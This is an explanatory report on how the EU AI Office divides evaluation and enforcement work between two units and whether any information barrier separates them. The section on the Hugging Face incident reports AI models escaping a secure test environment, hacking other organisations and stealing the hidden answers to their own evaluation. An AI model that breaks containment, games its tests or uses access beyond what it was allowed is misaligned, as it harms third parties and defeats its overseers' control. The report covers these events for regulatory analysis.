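# The EU AI Office's AI Safety Unit and Regulation and Compliance Unit: Division of Work and Information Barriers

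## The AI Office and the work of its two units

The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models under the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. These models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, can perform many different tasks, and companies can build them into many products. Two of the Office's units do most of this supervision. The AI Safety unit (internal code A3) tests models and studies the large-scale risks they may pose. The Regulation and Compliance unit (A2) works on applying the law uniformly and on infringements and sanctions. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine the companies whose models the Office examines, so those companies have reason to ask whether what the testers learn reaches the people who prepare a fine.

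### What the Act asks of model providers

The duties fall on the provider, which is the company or other body that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark, whether for payment or free of charge. This definition is in Article 3 of the Act. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the text with this year's changes marked. The Act applies wherever the provider is based, so American and Chinese developers come under it once they offer a model in Europe.

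Every provider of a general-purpose model must document certain information about the model and give that information to the authorities or to the companies that build on it. The provider must also have a copyright policy and publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the model's training content, as the European Commission explained in its press release of 31 July 2026, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. These duties have applied since August 2025. But for the first year, the Commission could not investigate breaches, order corrections or impose fines, as Soares (2026) pointed out in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

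Providers of the most capable models have further duties because those models may carry systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm specific to models of that class. The Commission's examples include models that help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, models that escape human control, and models that manipulate people on a large scale or endanger their fundamental rights. These providers must evaluate their models, including by deliberately attacking them to find weaknesses. They must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and tampering. The usual threshold is 10^25 floating-point operations, a measure of the computation used in training, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Why work at the EU AI Office?* (2024). The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold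 as carrying systemic risk, for instance after an alert from the scientific panel, 60 independent experts who advise it.

### A directorate inside the Commission

The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) created the Office. It took effect on 21 February 2024, before the Act that the Office enforces was adopted. Under the Decision, the Office is part of the administrative structure of DG CONNECT, the Commission's department for digital policy. It comes under that department's annual management plan and follows the Commission's internal processes. A footnote adds that, despite its name, the Office is not a "European Office" in the sense of the EU's Financial Regulation. It is also not an agency with its own legal personality. It is a directorate, one level below the department and one above the units.

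A few months later, on 29 May 2024, the Commission announced five units, which began work on 16 June. Euronews (2024) described the change as a restructuring of an existing unit that dealt with AI. The law firm CMS (2024) traced it to the old Directorate A of DG CONNECT and listed the new unit codes, A.1 to A.5. Lucilla Sioli, who had run the old directorate, became head of the Office.

According to the European Commission's *European AI Office* web page, the office had six units by May 2026, after adding one for AI in health and life science. It also had two adviser posts, one for science and one for international affairs. Recruitment notices from July 2026 show that A2 and A3 kept their names and codes. That month the Commission named Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as Lead Scientific Adviser, a post that had long been vacant. His brief includes model testing and evaluation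 as well as innovation and adoption.

That double brief is typical of the Office. Four of its six units promote AI by funding research, encouraging companies to adopt the technology, or looking for uses in medicine, weather modelling and other fields. The Office's tasks under its founding Decision include both enforcing the Act and speeding up the development and use of trustworthy AI.

### What each of the two units does

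The European Commission described the work of each unit in its May 2024 announcement, *Commission establishes AI Office to strengthen EU leadership*. The table lists those mandates alongside later information on heads and staff.

| | Regulation and Compliance (A2) | AI Safety (A3) |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate of May 2024 | Coordinate uniform application and enforcement of the Act with member states; contribute to investigations and possible infringements; administer sanctions | Identify systemic risks of very capable general-purpose models; work on possible mitigation measures and on approaches to evaluation and testing |
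| Head | Kilian Gross, from the start in 2024 | Matthieu Delescluse, appointed December 2025 |
| Typical staff | Lawyers with practice in EU digital, competition or product safety law | Mostly people with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity |
| Size in summer 2026 | Roughly 30 to 35 | 36 to just over 40 |

Gross led A2 when the units began, and EU Matrix, a directory of EU officials, still listed him there in April 2026. The AI Safety unit had no head for its first year and a half. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*, reported that the Commission had chosen Delescluse, an official with two decades of experience in digital policy. The unit's early recruits came from research and industry and included Jan Brauner from Oxford and the research institute RAND, Simon Möller from Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz from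 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models but cannot impose fines.

Even in 2024, the wording of the mandates separated the scientists' work from the lawyers' less cleanly than it first appears. A2 was to "contribute to" investigations, which leaves room for others to contribute, and the Commission did not say which unit would lead an investigation.

Two recruitment notices from July 2026 show more clearly how the work is now done. The first, the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), seeks contract staff for what the Commission calls the Office's enforcement team. The call covers both A2 and A3, and the Commission will place each recruit according to the candidate's strengths and its own needs. Technology specialists may run model evaluations and also detect and investigate infringements, in "multidisciplinary case teams" with legal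 and policy staff. Operations specialists may track dealings with each provider, sort incoming communications and prepare briefings.

The second notice, the European Commission's *Make a Difference* (2026), is for a legal officer in A2 only, who will assess compliance and advise on procedure. The legal officer will also help to investigate infringements in multidisciplinary case teams, so a team can include both someone who has tested a model and someone who is building a case against its provider. The two notices are the Commission's own descriptions of the jobs, more recent and more detailed than the 2024 mandates, and they suggest that the units normally work together. However, they are not procedural rules, and their lists of tasks are only indicative.

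The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, in *European Union, AI Office*, also tells applicants that the AI Safety unit implements and enforces the Act's section on general-purpose AI. On that account, A3 is itself an enforcement unit, and A2 handles the legal work.

### How many people do the work

Published staff numbers for the Office differ, mostly because they come from different dates. In May 2024 the Commission was aiming for about 140 people, made up of 60 existing staff and 80 new hires. By autumn 2025 the Office had more than 125 and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The Commission's web page still listed "more than 125" in May 2026, but this was probably an old count. A few weeks later Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, told a member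 of the European Parliament that the Office employed more than 140 people, over 40 of them in AI Safety, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

The figures for the AI Safety unit are harder to reconcile. In late July, The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* put the unit that evaluates the most advanced models at 36 people, fewer than Virkkunen had given in June. The Next Web may have used an older count or left out some temporary or seconded staff, or a few people may have left. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (2026) put A2 and A3 together at 71 people. That leaves about 35 for A2 if AI Safety has 36, and about 30 if AI Safety has just over 40.

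Several members of the European Parliament think this is too few. Axel Voss argued in December 2024 that the two units alone needed at least 200 people, nearly three times what they had in the summer of 2026. In May 2026 Voss and four colleagues from other political groups wrote to the Commission that the Office's resources did not match its tasks. Transformer found that hiring is slow, partly because recruits must be EU citizens and partly because AI companies pay far more. With about 70 people across the two units, a strict separation of testers from enforcers would also be hard to staff.

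### The Digital Omnibus and the 38 extra staff

The Office's workload grew in July 2026, when the EU adopted Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. This law amends the AI Act and extends the Office's supervision beyond models to some AI systems. A system is the product that people use, such as a chatbot, and is built on a model. The Office now supervises systems whose provider also made the underlying model, as well as systems that form part of very large online platforms and search engines.

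CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists exceptions, including AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, and AI for law enforcement, border management, financial institutions and the courts. AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, explains in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* that national authorities supervise these systems. Much of the new work is still to come, because the same law postponed the rules on high-risk systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for systems inside regulated products.

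On 31 July 2026 the Associated Press reported that the EU had rolled out a "new team" and was expanding the Office by 38 people who would begin monitoring AI companies, in a story published by ABC News as *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). The Omnibus probably also explains the figure of 38. There is little to support the story's implication that a new unit opened that day. The European Commission mentioned neither a new unit nor 38 recruits in its press release of the same date, and its July call for enforcement staff was mainly for A2 and A3.

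The same number appears in the financial statement attached to the Commission's original Omnibus proposal of November 2025 (copy held by the Council of the European Union). The Commission estimated that the Office would need 38 additional full-time posts for its new enforcement tasks, on top of 15 that it could fill by moving existing staff. The total of 53 matches the figure in *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Because the numbers match, the 38 of July are probably these 38 additional posts, which would make them posts for supervising AI systems. Their holders would request documentation, deal with complaints and serious incidents, assess some high-risk systems before release and work on penalties, which is separate from testing general-purpose models.

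The July call for contract staff gives a similar number, about 40 posts across 2027, but these depend on budgets that the EU had not yet settled. It is unclear whether they include some of the 38.

The financial statement also bears on whether the Commission wants its testers and enforcers apart, because the Commission was counting on staff to share knowledge within the Office. One of its arguments for putting the Office in charge of systems was that this work would gain from "synergies" with the evaluation of models. Staff who understood a company's model would be better placed to monitor the products built on it and to enforce the rules against them.

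### Whose powers the units use

Neither unit has legal powers of its own. Article 3(47) of the Act defines the AI Office as a function of the Commission and provides that references to the Office count as references to the Commission. The Omnibus left this definition in place. The Commission is therefore the legal actor whenever the Act assigns a task to the Office. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) reports that since 2 August the Commission, "acting through" the Office, has held the powers to request information, obtain access to models, require corrective measures and impose fines.

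The Decision that founded the AI Office does not mention units. It assigns tasks to the Office as a whole, and one of these is to investigate possible infringements, "including by" collecting complaints, helping to prepare Commission decisions and conducting evaluations. Testing a model and preparing a case are therefore part of the same task under the Decision. Only the May 2024 press release, which is not binding, separates the two.

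An evaluator in A3 who tests a model under the Act is therefore using the Commission's power, and so is a lawyer in A2 who drafts the decision to fine its provider. A company that hands over information in response to a formal request gives it to the Commission, whichever unit sent the request. The Commission can also change how work is divided between the units, merge them or move staff between them without seeking approval from Parliament and the member states. It created the health unit without any change to the Act.

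## How an evaluation can lead to a fine

The Commission's powers over providers of general-purpose models are in Articles 89 to 94 of the AI Act, and its power to fine them is in Article 101. In order of severity, the AI Office monitors providers, requests information, evaluates a model and requests changes, and the Commission can then impose a fine. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the requests for information, evaluations and requests for changes as designed to escalate in that order. The Commission does not have to follow the order, so it can fine a provider without evaluating its model, and not every evaluation leads to a fine.

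### Monitoring, alerts and requests for information

Under Article 89, the Office may monitor whether providers comply with the Act, including whether they follow the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The Code is a voluntary set of commitments that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and others have signed. Companies that build products on another firm's model may complain to the Office that the firm has broken the rules.

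Under Article 90, the scientific panel can send the Office a "qualified alert", with reasons, if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. After informing the AI Board, which represents the member states, the Commission may use all its powers under this part of the Act to investigate. In July 2025 the Commission planned to rely on these alerts during the year before its full powers began (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*). But it appointed the panel's experts only in June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*), so nobody could send an alert for most of that year.

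Article 91 lets the Commission request the documents that a provider must keep under the Act and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The request must give its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Before sending it, the Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. Until August 2026 a provider could decline to answer.

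### The two purposes of an evaluation

Under Article 92, the Office may evaluate a model after consulting the Board. It can do so to check whether the provider complies with the Act, if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks at EU level, in particular after a qualified alert from the panel. The Office can investigate systemic risks without suspecting that the provider has broken a rule.

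The same test could serve both purposes. Suppose a provider reports that its model gives no useful help with building a biological weapon. The Office could test the model to check whether the provider's own evaluation was adequate, which is a question of compliance. It could also run the same test, possibly with identical prompts and results, to find out how dangerous the model is, regardless of what the provider has done.

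Article 55 obliges providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce those risks. If an evaluator finds a dangerous ability that the provider overlooked, the finding is therefore both information about the risk and possible evidence of a breach.

Before the Commission requests access to a model, the Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider about its internal testing and safeguards. The Commission may request access through an application programming interface (API), which lets it send the model inputs and receive outputs, or through other technical means, including the source code. It must give reasons, set a deadline and mention the fine for refusing. It may also appoint independent experts to evaluate the model on its behalf.

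### From a test result to a demand for changes

Article 93(1) allows the Commission, where necessary and appropriate, to ask a provider to:

- comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the duty of non-EU providers to appoint a representative in the EU (point a);
- reduce a risk, where an Article 92 evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level (point b);
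- restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it (point c).

Under point (b), the Commission can demand risk mitigation only if it has the result of an Article 92 evaluation. A news report, a leak or the provider's own documents are not enough on their own. The Commission cannot use point (a) instead, because that point does not mention Article 55, which contains the main duties on systemic risk. A test that the AI Safety unit ran with voluntary access would probably count only if the Office had conducted it as an Article 92 evaluation, after consulting the Board.

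The evaluators' finding is therefore a legal condition for the demand. Whoever drafts the demand must know enough about the finding to show that the concern is serious and substantiated. If the provider ignores the demand, the Commission can fine it for doing so without proving that the provider also broke Article 55.

The Office may hold another structured dialogue before it requests a measure. If a provider offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk during this dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where a company can end an investigation without a formal finding against it by offering to change its behaviour.

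Point (c) suggests that the Office can restrict models from the European market, although Barry Scannell, a technology partner at the law firm William Fry, told MLex (2026) that it cannot. His practical concerns are more convincing. A model may remain available on the internet, and the main sanction for a provider that ignores the Commission is still a fine.

### The fine and the right to reply

The maximum fine under Article 101 is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would be more than EUR 9 billion, by Christoph's estimate. The Commission must find that the provider, intentionally or negligently, did one of the following:

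- infringed the relevant rules of the Act;
- failed to comply with a request for information, or gave incorrect, incomplete or misleading information;
- failed to comply with a measure requested under Article 93;
- failed to give access to a model for an Article 92 evaluation.

An evaluation can contribute to a fine on any of these grounds. It may reveal a breach of the rules, show that the provider's earlier answers were misleading, or lead to a request for mitigation that the provider ignores. Blocking an evaluation is a separate offence, "finable on its own", as Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web.

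Christoph gives a lower maximum fine, 1% of turnover or EUR 7.5 million, for refusing information or access. This appears to be a mistake, because Article 101(1) sets the same maximum for all four grounds. The lower figures match those in Article 99 for giving misleading information to national authorities and certification bodies.

When setting the amount of a fine, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and any commitments the provider made under Article 93 or in the code of practice. Before it imposes the fine, it must send the provider a written statement of the suspected infringements (its preliminary findings) and give the provider a chance to respond. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

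Article 94 also gives providers the procedural rights that companies have under the EU's general law on market surveillance. The Commission must state the exact grounds for a measure and explain how the provider can challenge it. Before taking the measure, it must give the provider at least ten working days to be heard, unless the matter is too urgent.

### Detailed rules for tests and proceedings

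The Act leaves much of the procedure to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which covers both evaluations and fines. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, eight days after the enforcement powers began.

Article 2 deals with access. When the Commission formally requests access to a model, it must specify the technical means, the components it wants and the time limit. It may also set minimum requirements for speed and capacity, so that a slow connection does not ruin the test. Besides an API and source code, it can ask for:

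- the model's weights, which are the numerical values that the model learned in training;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the means to inspect and modify the state of the system while evaluators interact with it;
- the levels of access that the provider's own employees have.

The provider must not impose technical or other limits that materially impede the evaluation. The Commission can also require it to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do, as far as necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. Otherwise, the provider could read the test questions in the logs and adjust the model or prepare its defence. The Implementing Regulation has no equivalent rule for keeping information from other Commission staff.

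Article 3 covers outside experts. When the Commission assesses an expert's independence, it must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, as well as contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. The provider can object to the choice of expert. The experts must protect the sensitive information they receive but keep it available to the Commission. Hiring outside experts therefore does not in itself keep findings from the people who prepare fines.

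Under Article 5, the Commission can open formal proceedings that may lead to a fine. Article 5(2) allows it to use its powers under the Act before opening proceedings. The Office can therefore request documents, test a model and ask for mitigation first, then open a case based on what it has learned. Even if no proceedings are open during an evaluation, the results may be used in a later case against the provider.

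Article 5(3) allows the Commission to take urgent interim measures before proceedings open, including stopping a provider from making a model available on the market. There must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and the Commission must find, on a first examination of the evidence, that there appears to be an infringement (a prima facie finding). A worrying test result could supply much of that evidence within days.

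Interim measures may be open to challenge in court because Articles 89 to 94 of the Act do not mention them. The Commission based the Implementing Regulation on its power to set detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards. A provider could argue that a temporary ban is a new power that goes beyond a procedural arrangement.

Once the provider receives the preliminary findings, it has at least 21 days under Article 7 to reply in writing, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. Article 8 then entitles it to see the file. The provider itself receives the documents that the Commission mentions in its findings, with business secrets removed. Outside lawyers, economists and technical experts whom it names in advance can normally see the whole file unredacted, but they may not pass on the contents.

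The Commission can generally withhold its internal documents, though it may disclose and use whatever it needs to prove an infringement. If the Commission relies on an evaluation report in its findings, the provider will get at least a redacted copy so that it can defend itself.

The file can also include material that companies supplied voluntarily. When the Commission obtains documents for proceedings from a company that provides them voluntarily, the company agrees under Article 9 that the Commission may grant access to them under Article 8.

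Article 10 gives the Commission five years to impose a fine, counted from the day of the conduct or, if the conduct continues, from the day it stops. A request for access to evaluate a model restarts the five years, as do requests for information, invitations to a structured dialogue and the opening of proceedings. The overall limit is ten years, not counting time spent in court.

Article 10 does not distinguish between evaluations of compliance and evaluations of systemic risk, so a request to study a model's dangers might give the Commission more time to fine the model's provider. The provider could object that a purely scientific study does not count, because the article covers only steps in an investigation of conduct that can lead to a fine, but no court has settled this.

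### The first requests for information

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55.

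Virkkunen described the content in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models about:

- cybersecurity and physical security, including how they prevent people or an AI from stealing a model;
- how much access they give to outside evaluators and what they do with outside safety recommendations;
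- how they monitor the use of a model after its release.

The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules, including some that had not published the required summary of their training data and some that had not answered informal questions about copyright. Virkkunen added that the Commission did not send the safety questions to every provider, because it had been in close dialogue with some of them in previous months. Information that a provider gives the Office informally can therefore make a formal request unnecessary.

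Each request was titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company does not have to answer a simple request but risks a fine if it gives a misleading answer, and the Commission can then follow up with a binding decision. Article 91 of the AI Act does not distinguish between simple requests and binding decisions, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with a request. Even so, Euractiv described a similar two-step procedure, in which the Commission sends a second request to a company that has not replied and can fine it if it still does not answer.

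Little is public about the replies to the August requests. On 23 November the Office briefed the scientific panel on its first enforcement actions, but the Commission's summary of the meeting gives no results. By early December the Commission had not announced an Article 92 evaluation of any model or any proceedings against a provider. The closest known precedent for access to a model predates the new powers. The Next Web reported that the EU sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June 2026.

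### The Hugging Face incident

The first serious test of these powers began in July 2026, when OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a secure test environment. The models reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software, then hacked into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. According to The Next Web, they did this to steal the hidden answers to their own evaluation.

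Anthropic later said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Around the beginning of September, another incident involving OpenAI's models became public, in which they targeted a German website.

*EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (Foo) reports that the Commission was in informal talks with both companies by 31 July, two days before its powers began. The companies handed over documents voluntarily. The Office judged these documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Euronews. *KI-Angriffe* (dpa-AFX, 2026) reported these requests, which were separate from the August ones, on 9 October.

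The scientific panel held a special meeting on the incidents that same day and later contributed questions to the requests. The Commission asked both companies about every case in which a model had escaped containment and whether the EU was affected. It also asked what they had since changed in their risk assessment and safety and security practices. In November it was seeking information on reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

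The press has often called this an investigation, which it is in the ordinary sense, but formally the case has not gone beyond Article 91. In early December a spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg's sources as saying that formal proceedings could open in December or January.

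If they do, the first case under these rules may begin with documents rather than a test by the AI Safety unit. The Commission can lawfully open proceedings without an evaluation, but under Article 93(1)(b) it could not demand that OpenAI reduce a systemic risk until it had evaluated a model. It could also order an evaluation to check compliance if the replies prove insufficient.

Evaluators who test the model might learn how readily it tries to escape and how good it is at breaking into other systems. They would learn less about whether OpenAI's test environment was secure enough in July. For that, they would need the company's records and perhaps access to its infrastructure. They would also need lawyers to judge whether the precautions met Article 55, so the case would probably need both units.

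Uuk reports that the campaign groups The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain wrote an open letter to EU leaders calling on the Commission to follow up its requests with the full range of its powers, from evaluations to market removal and fines.

### The exemption for testing before release

The Commission may not be able to do this in the Hugging Face case, because the hack happened during a test. Article 2(8), in the current text reproduced by Osborne Clarke, exempts research, testing and development activity on AI models before a provider places them on the market, but not "testing in real world conditions". Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment, a question raised in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

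If the exemption applies, the Act did not cover how OpenAI ran the test, and the Commission cannot fine the company for it. OpenAI could also dispute the earlier steps. The purpose of an Article 91 request must be to assess compliance, and a provider can argue that there is nothing to assess if no rule applied.

The exemption applies only to activity before release, so it would not cover any of the models if OpenAI had already released them in the EU. MLex described the models as unreleased, while The Next Web reported that they included Sol, OpenAI's flagship.

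The exception for real-world testing may not help the Commission much. The Act defines testing in real-world conditions as the temporary testing of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulated environment, in order to gather data. This describes a planned trial, whereas OpenAI intended to keep its models inside the test environment. The escape therefore does not fit the definition well, even though a model that attacks a live website is acting in the real world.

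The Commission also told MLex that internal use of a model, such as the testing by OpenAI and Anthropic, might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Article 3 defines placing on the market as supplying a model for the first time for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity. Testing a model internally does not seem to supply it to the market.

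Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, partly supports the Commission. It excludes a provider's own model from the obligations if the provider uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. This implies that some internal uses may be covered. But the recital is not binding, and it does not mention tests.

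The Commission could also avoid the question by looking at the company's general practices. OpenAI already has models on the EU market and must assess and reduce their systemic risks. Under another recital of the Act, providers should evaluate such models, particularly before release, so some of the work Article 55 requires takes place during the exempt period. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission would then have to connect that failure to a model the Act covers, and its questions about changes to risk assessment and safety practices would help it do so.

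OpenAI itself may have treated the incident as falling under the AI Act. Euractiv linked to one of its earlier articles, whose web address indicates that the company notified the EU of the hack under the Act. However, a company may report an incident as a precaution, without accepting that it had to.

Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that a case-by-case approach is "not enough for legal certainty". Lagodinsky wants the Commission to explain how it reads the exemption, and says the Act would need updating if the exemption is very broad. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute argues that the exemption cannot create a "regulatory black hole" once an experimental agent starts operating in the real world. Virkkunen said in October that the existing rules were adequate to deal with rogue agents, according to The News International's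 *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026).

Uuk's argument is attractive as policy, since an escaped model can do the same damage whether or not its developer has released it. It is weaker as a reading of the current text, because the exemption depends on when the activity takes place and has no exception for accidents. If the Commission fines either company over these incidents, it will have to explain why the exemption does not apply, and the company can ask the Court of Justice to review that reasoning.

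## What an information barrier is and whether the Office has one

If the Commission opens a case against OpenAI or Anthropic, the officials who prepare it may want everything the AI Safety unit has learned about the company's models. The kind of separation between the two units determines whether anything would stop them from getting it. "Separation" can mean at least four things, two of which place no limit on what those officials may learn or use.

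### Four kinds of separation

Suppose an evaluator in the AI Safety unit finds that a model can write working malware, although its provider told the Office it could not. A case handler, an official who prepares a possible fine, would find this result very useful.

Placing the two officials in separate units determines who manages them and who normally does which job, but it does not limit what they tell each other.

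A public body can also bar the people who examine a company from deciding what happens to it, so that someone not already committed to a view of the evidence makes the decision. Article 28 of the AI Act sets a rule of this kind for the national authorities that approve certification bodies. The staff who assess a certification body may not decide whether to approve it, but the people who decide can still read the whole assessment.

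An information barrier is a binding rule that stops some staff from receiving information held by other staff in the same body. It has to identify the people on each side and cover conversations as well as documents. It also needs controls to enforce it, such as separate folders, access logs and an official who must approve any exchange. In the example, the case handler would not learn about the malware unless the rule let evaluators refer serious findings.

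A use restriction allows people to know information but forbids them from using it for a given purpose. The case handler could read the malware result, but the Commission could not base a fine on it. The drafters must decide whether the restriction also covers indirect use. If it does not, the case handler could read the result, ask the provider for its own malware tests and base the fine on those.

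| Arrangement | What it controls | Can the case handler read the result? | Can the Commission use it for a fine? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate units | Who normally does which job | Yes | Yes |
| Separate decision-makers | Who decides the case | Yes | Yes |
| Information barrier | Who receives the information | No | Only if the rule allows a referral |
| Use restriction | What the information is used for | Yes | No |

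The European Commission included both a barrier and a use restriction in Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, but they apply to people outside the Commission. Outside advisers who see the unredacted file in a case against a provider may not pass its contents to the provider's own staff, and may use the documents only in that case or in related proceedings under the Act.

The rule also covers advisers who go to work for the provider or one of its competitors during the investigation or in the three years after it. They must inform the Commission, confirm that they no longer have access to the documents and promise to keep the contents secret.

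Secrecy towards outsiders differs from all four arrangements, because an official who may not tell a journalist about a model's source code can still discuss it with a colleague. The independence of outside experts is also different. It concerns their ties to companies, and an independent expert still gives the Commission the results of an evaluation.

Members of the scientific panel have also each signed declarations of confidentiality and commitment, according to the European Commission. The panel still contributed questions to the formal requests that the Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic in the autumn.

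### Hard cases

Both units report to one director, Lucilla Sioli. They can still have a barrier between them, but it must also bind her. Otherwise, she could read the malware result and tell the Regulation and Compliance unit to open a case, and the case handlers would be acting on a finding they had never seen. The rule could let the director see both units' information but leave the decision to open a case to someone else, or it could keep individual findings from her. The same problem arises at each level above her, because the Commission itself adopts the fine.

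Another difficult case is a safety engineer who drafts the technical annex to preliminary findings. If the engineer also tested the model, there is no barrier in that case, though the decision-maker may still be separate if someone else decides on the fine. An engineer who had never worked on the model could draft the annex from the case file without breaching a barrier. A workable barrier might therefore have to assign people to one side or the other for each case, regardless of their unit.

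An evaluator might also just tell a case handler where to look, for instance by suggesting that they request the logs of a particular cyber test. This breaches an information barrier even if the evaluator reveals no result, because the case handler learns that the logs are worth requesting. It does not breach a use restriction that covers only direct evidence, since the Commission would prove its case with logs from the provider.

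A ban on indirect use would cover the tip, but the provider would struggle to show that there had been one, because the Commission does not have to say in a request for information what made it suspicious.

An employee who moves from AI Safety to Regulation and Compliance will still remember what was in the files they left behind. An information barrier needs a rule for this, such as keeping the employee off cases against providers whose models they have tested. A restriction on how the information may be used works better, because it applies wherever the employee works. The Office is likely to face this problem, since it recruits for both units through a single call.

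### What the legal texts provide

The Office's founding Decision, the AI Act and the Implementing Regulation do not create an information barrier between the two units, and none of them prohibits using an evaluation to support a fine.

The European Commission's Decision founding the Office lists developing tests and benchmarks and monitoring unforeseen risks as separate tasks, distinct from the evaluations that form part of infringement investigations. The Office can therefore do scientific work without suspecting an infringement, but the Decision has no rule on who may see the results.

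Some AI systems fall under both the AI Act and the EU's laws on online platforms and digital markets, which the Commission also enforces. The Decision also requires the Office to ensure that enforcement of those laws is "fully coordinated" with enforcement of the AI Act, which would be difficult if the Office could not share what it knows.

Article 78 of the EU AI Act sets the general rule on confidentiality. The Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the Act must respect the confidentiality of the information they obtain. The rule is meant to protect trade secrets and source code, and also to help enforcement by protecting the effective implementation of the Act, particularly inspections and investigations, and the conduct of administrative proceedings.

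Article 78 does not appear to forbid an evaluator from sending a report to a lawyer in the next unit, because the information stays inside the Commission. A provider would have a weak argument that the article, because it also binds individuals, requires evaluators to keep information secret even from colleagues. Those colleagues are applying the Act too, and the article protects their investigations.

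A provider would find more support in Article 78(2). Authorities may request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing risk and exercising their powers, and they must delete it once they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for. If the Office gained access to a model to study systemic risk, the provider could argue that this purpose ends with the study and that the Commission may not keep the data to support a fine.

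However, a duty to delete data later does not prohibit using them for another purpose before then. It is also unclear whether "the data collected" include the evaluators' own conclusions or only material from the provider, such as model weights and outputs. The Commission could avoid much of the dispute by stating in its request that it is also checking compliance, although Article 92 allows this only if the information it has already requested is insufficient.

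Article 78(3) restricts access inside an authority, but for a different reason. When police, immigration or asylum authorities are themselves the providers of certain high-risk AI systems, the technical documents stay on their premises. Only staff of the market surveillance authority (the national body that checks products) who have the right security clearance may see them. This rule creates a barrier between colleagues, which shows that the EU's legislators knew how to write one. But because access depends on clearance, the rule would not stop a cleared official from both examining the documents and helping to penalise the provider.

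According to the explanatory text on the European Commission's *Recital 167* web page, the aim of these duties is "trustful and constructive cooperation" between EU and national authorities. Authorities share information more readily if they trust each other to protect it. The recital does not mention separation within an authority.

The articles of the Implementing Regulation refer only to "the Commission" and do not distinguish evaluators from case handlers. The Regulation would have been an obvious place for a barrier, because it covers both the evaluation of models and the procedure for fines.

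Article 8(5) of the Regulation lets the Commission withhold internal documents from a provider, but does not prevent it from "disclosing and using information necessary to prove an infringement". An evaluation report is therefore not unusable just because it is an internal document. This exception applies only to Article 8(5), so it would not automatically override a barrier in another rule.

The Regulation is less clear about information that providers give voluntarily. Article 9 covers access to documents that companies supply voluntarily, but only those the Commission obtains for proceedings it has opened. The Regulation has no specific rule for documents or model access that a provider offered earlier, perhaps to help the Office understand a risk, so the provider has no express protection if the Commission later wants to use what it learned.

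### How the Office appears to work

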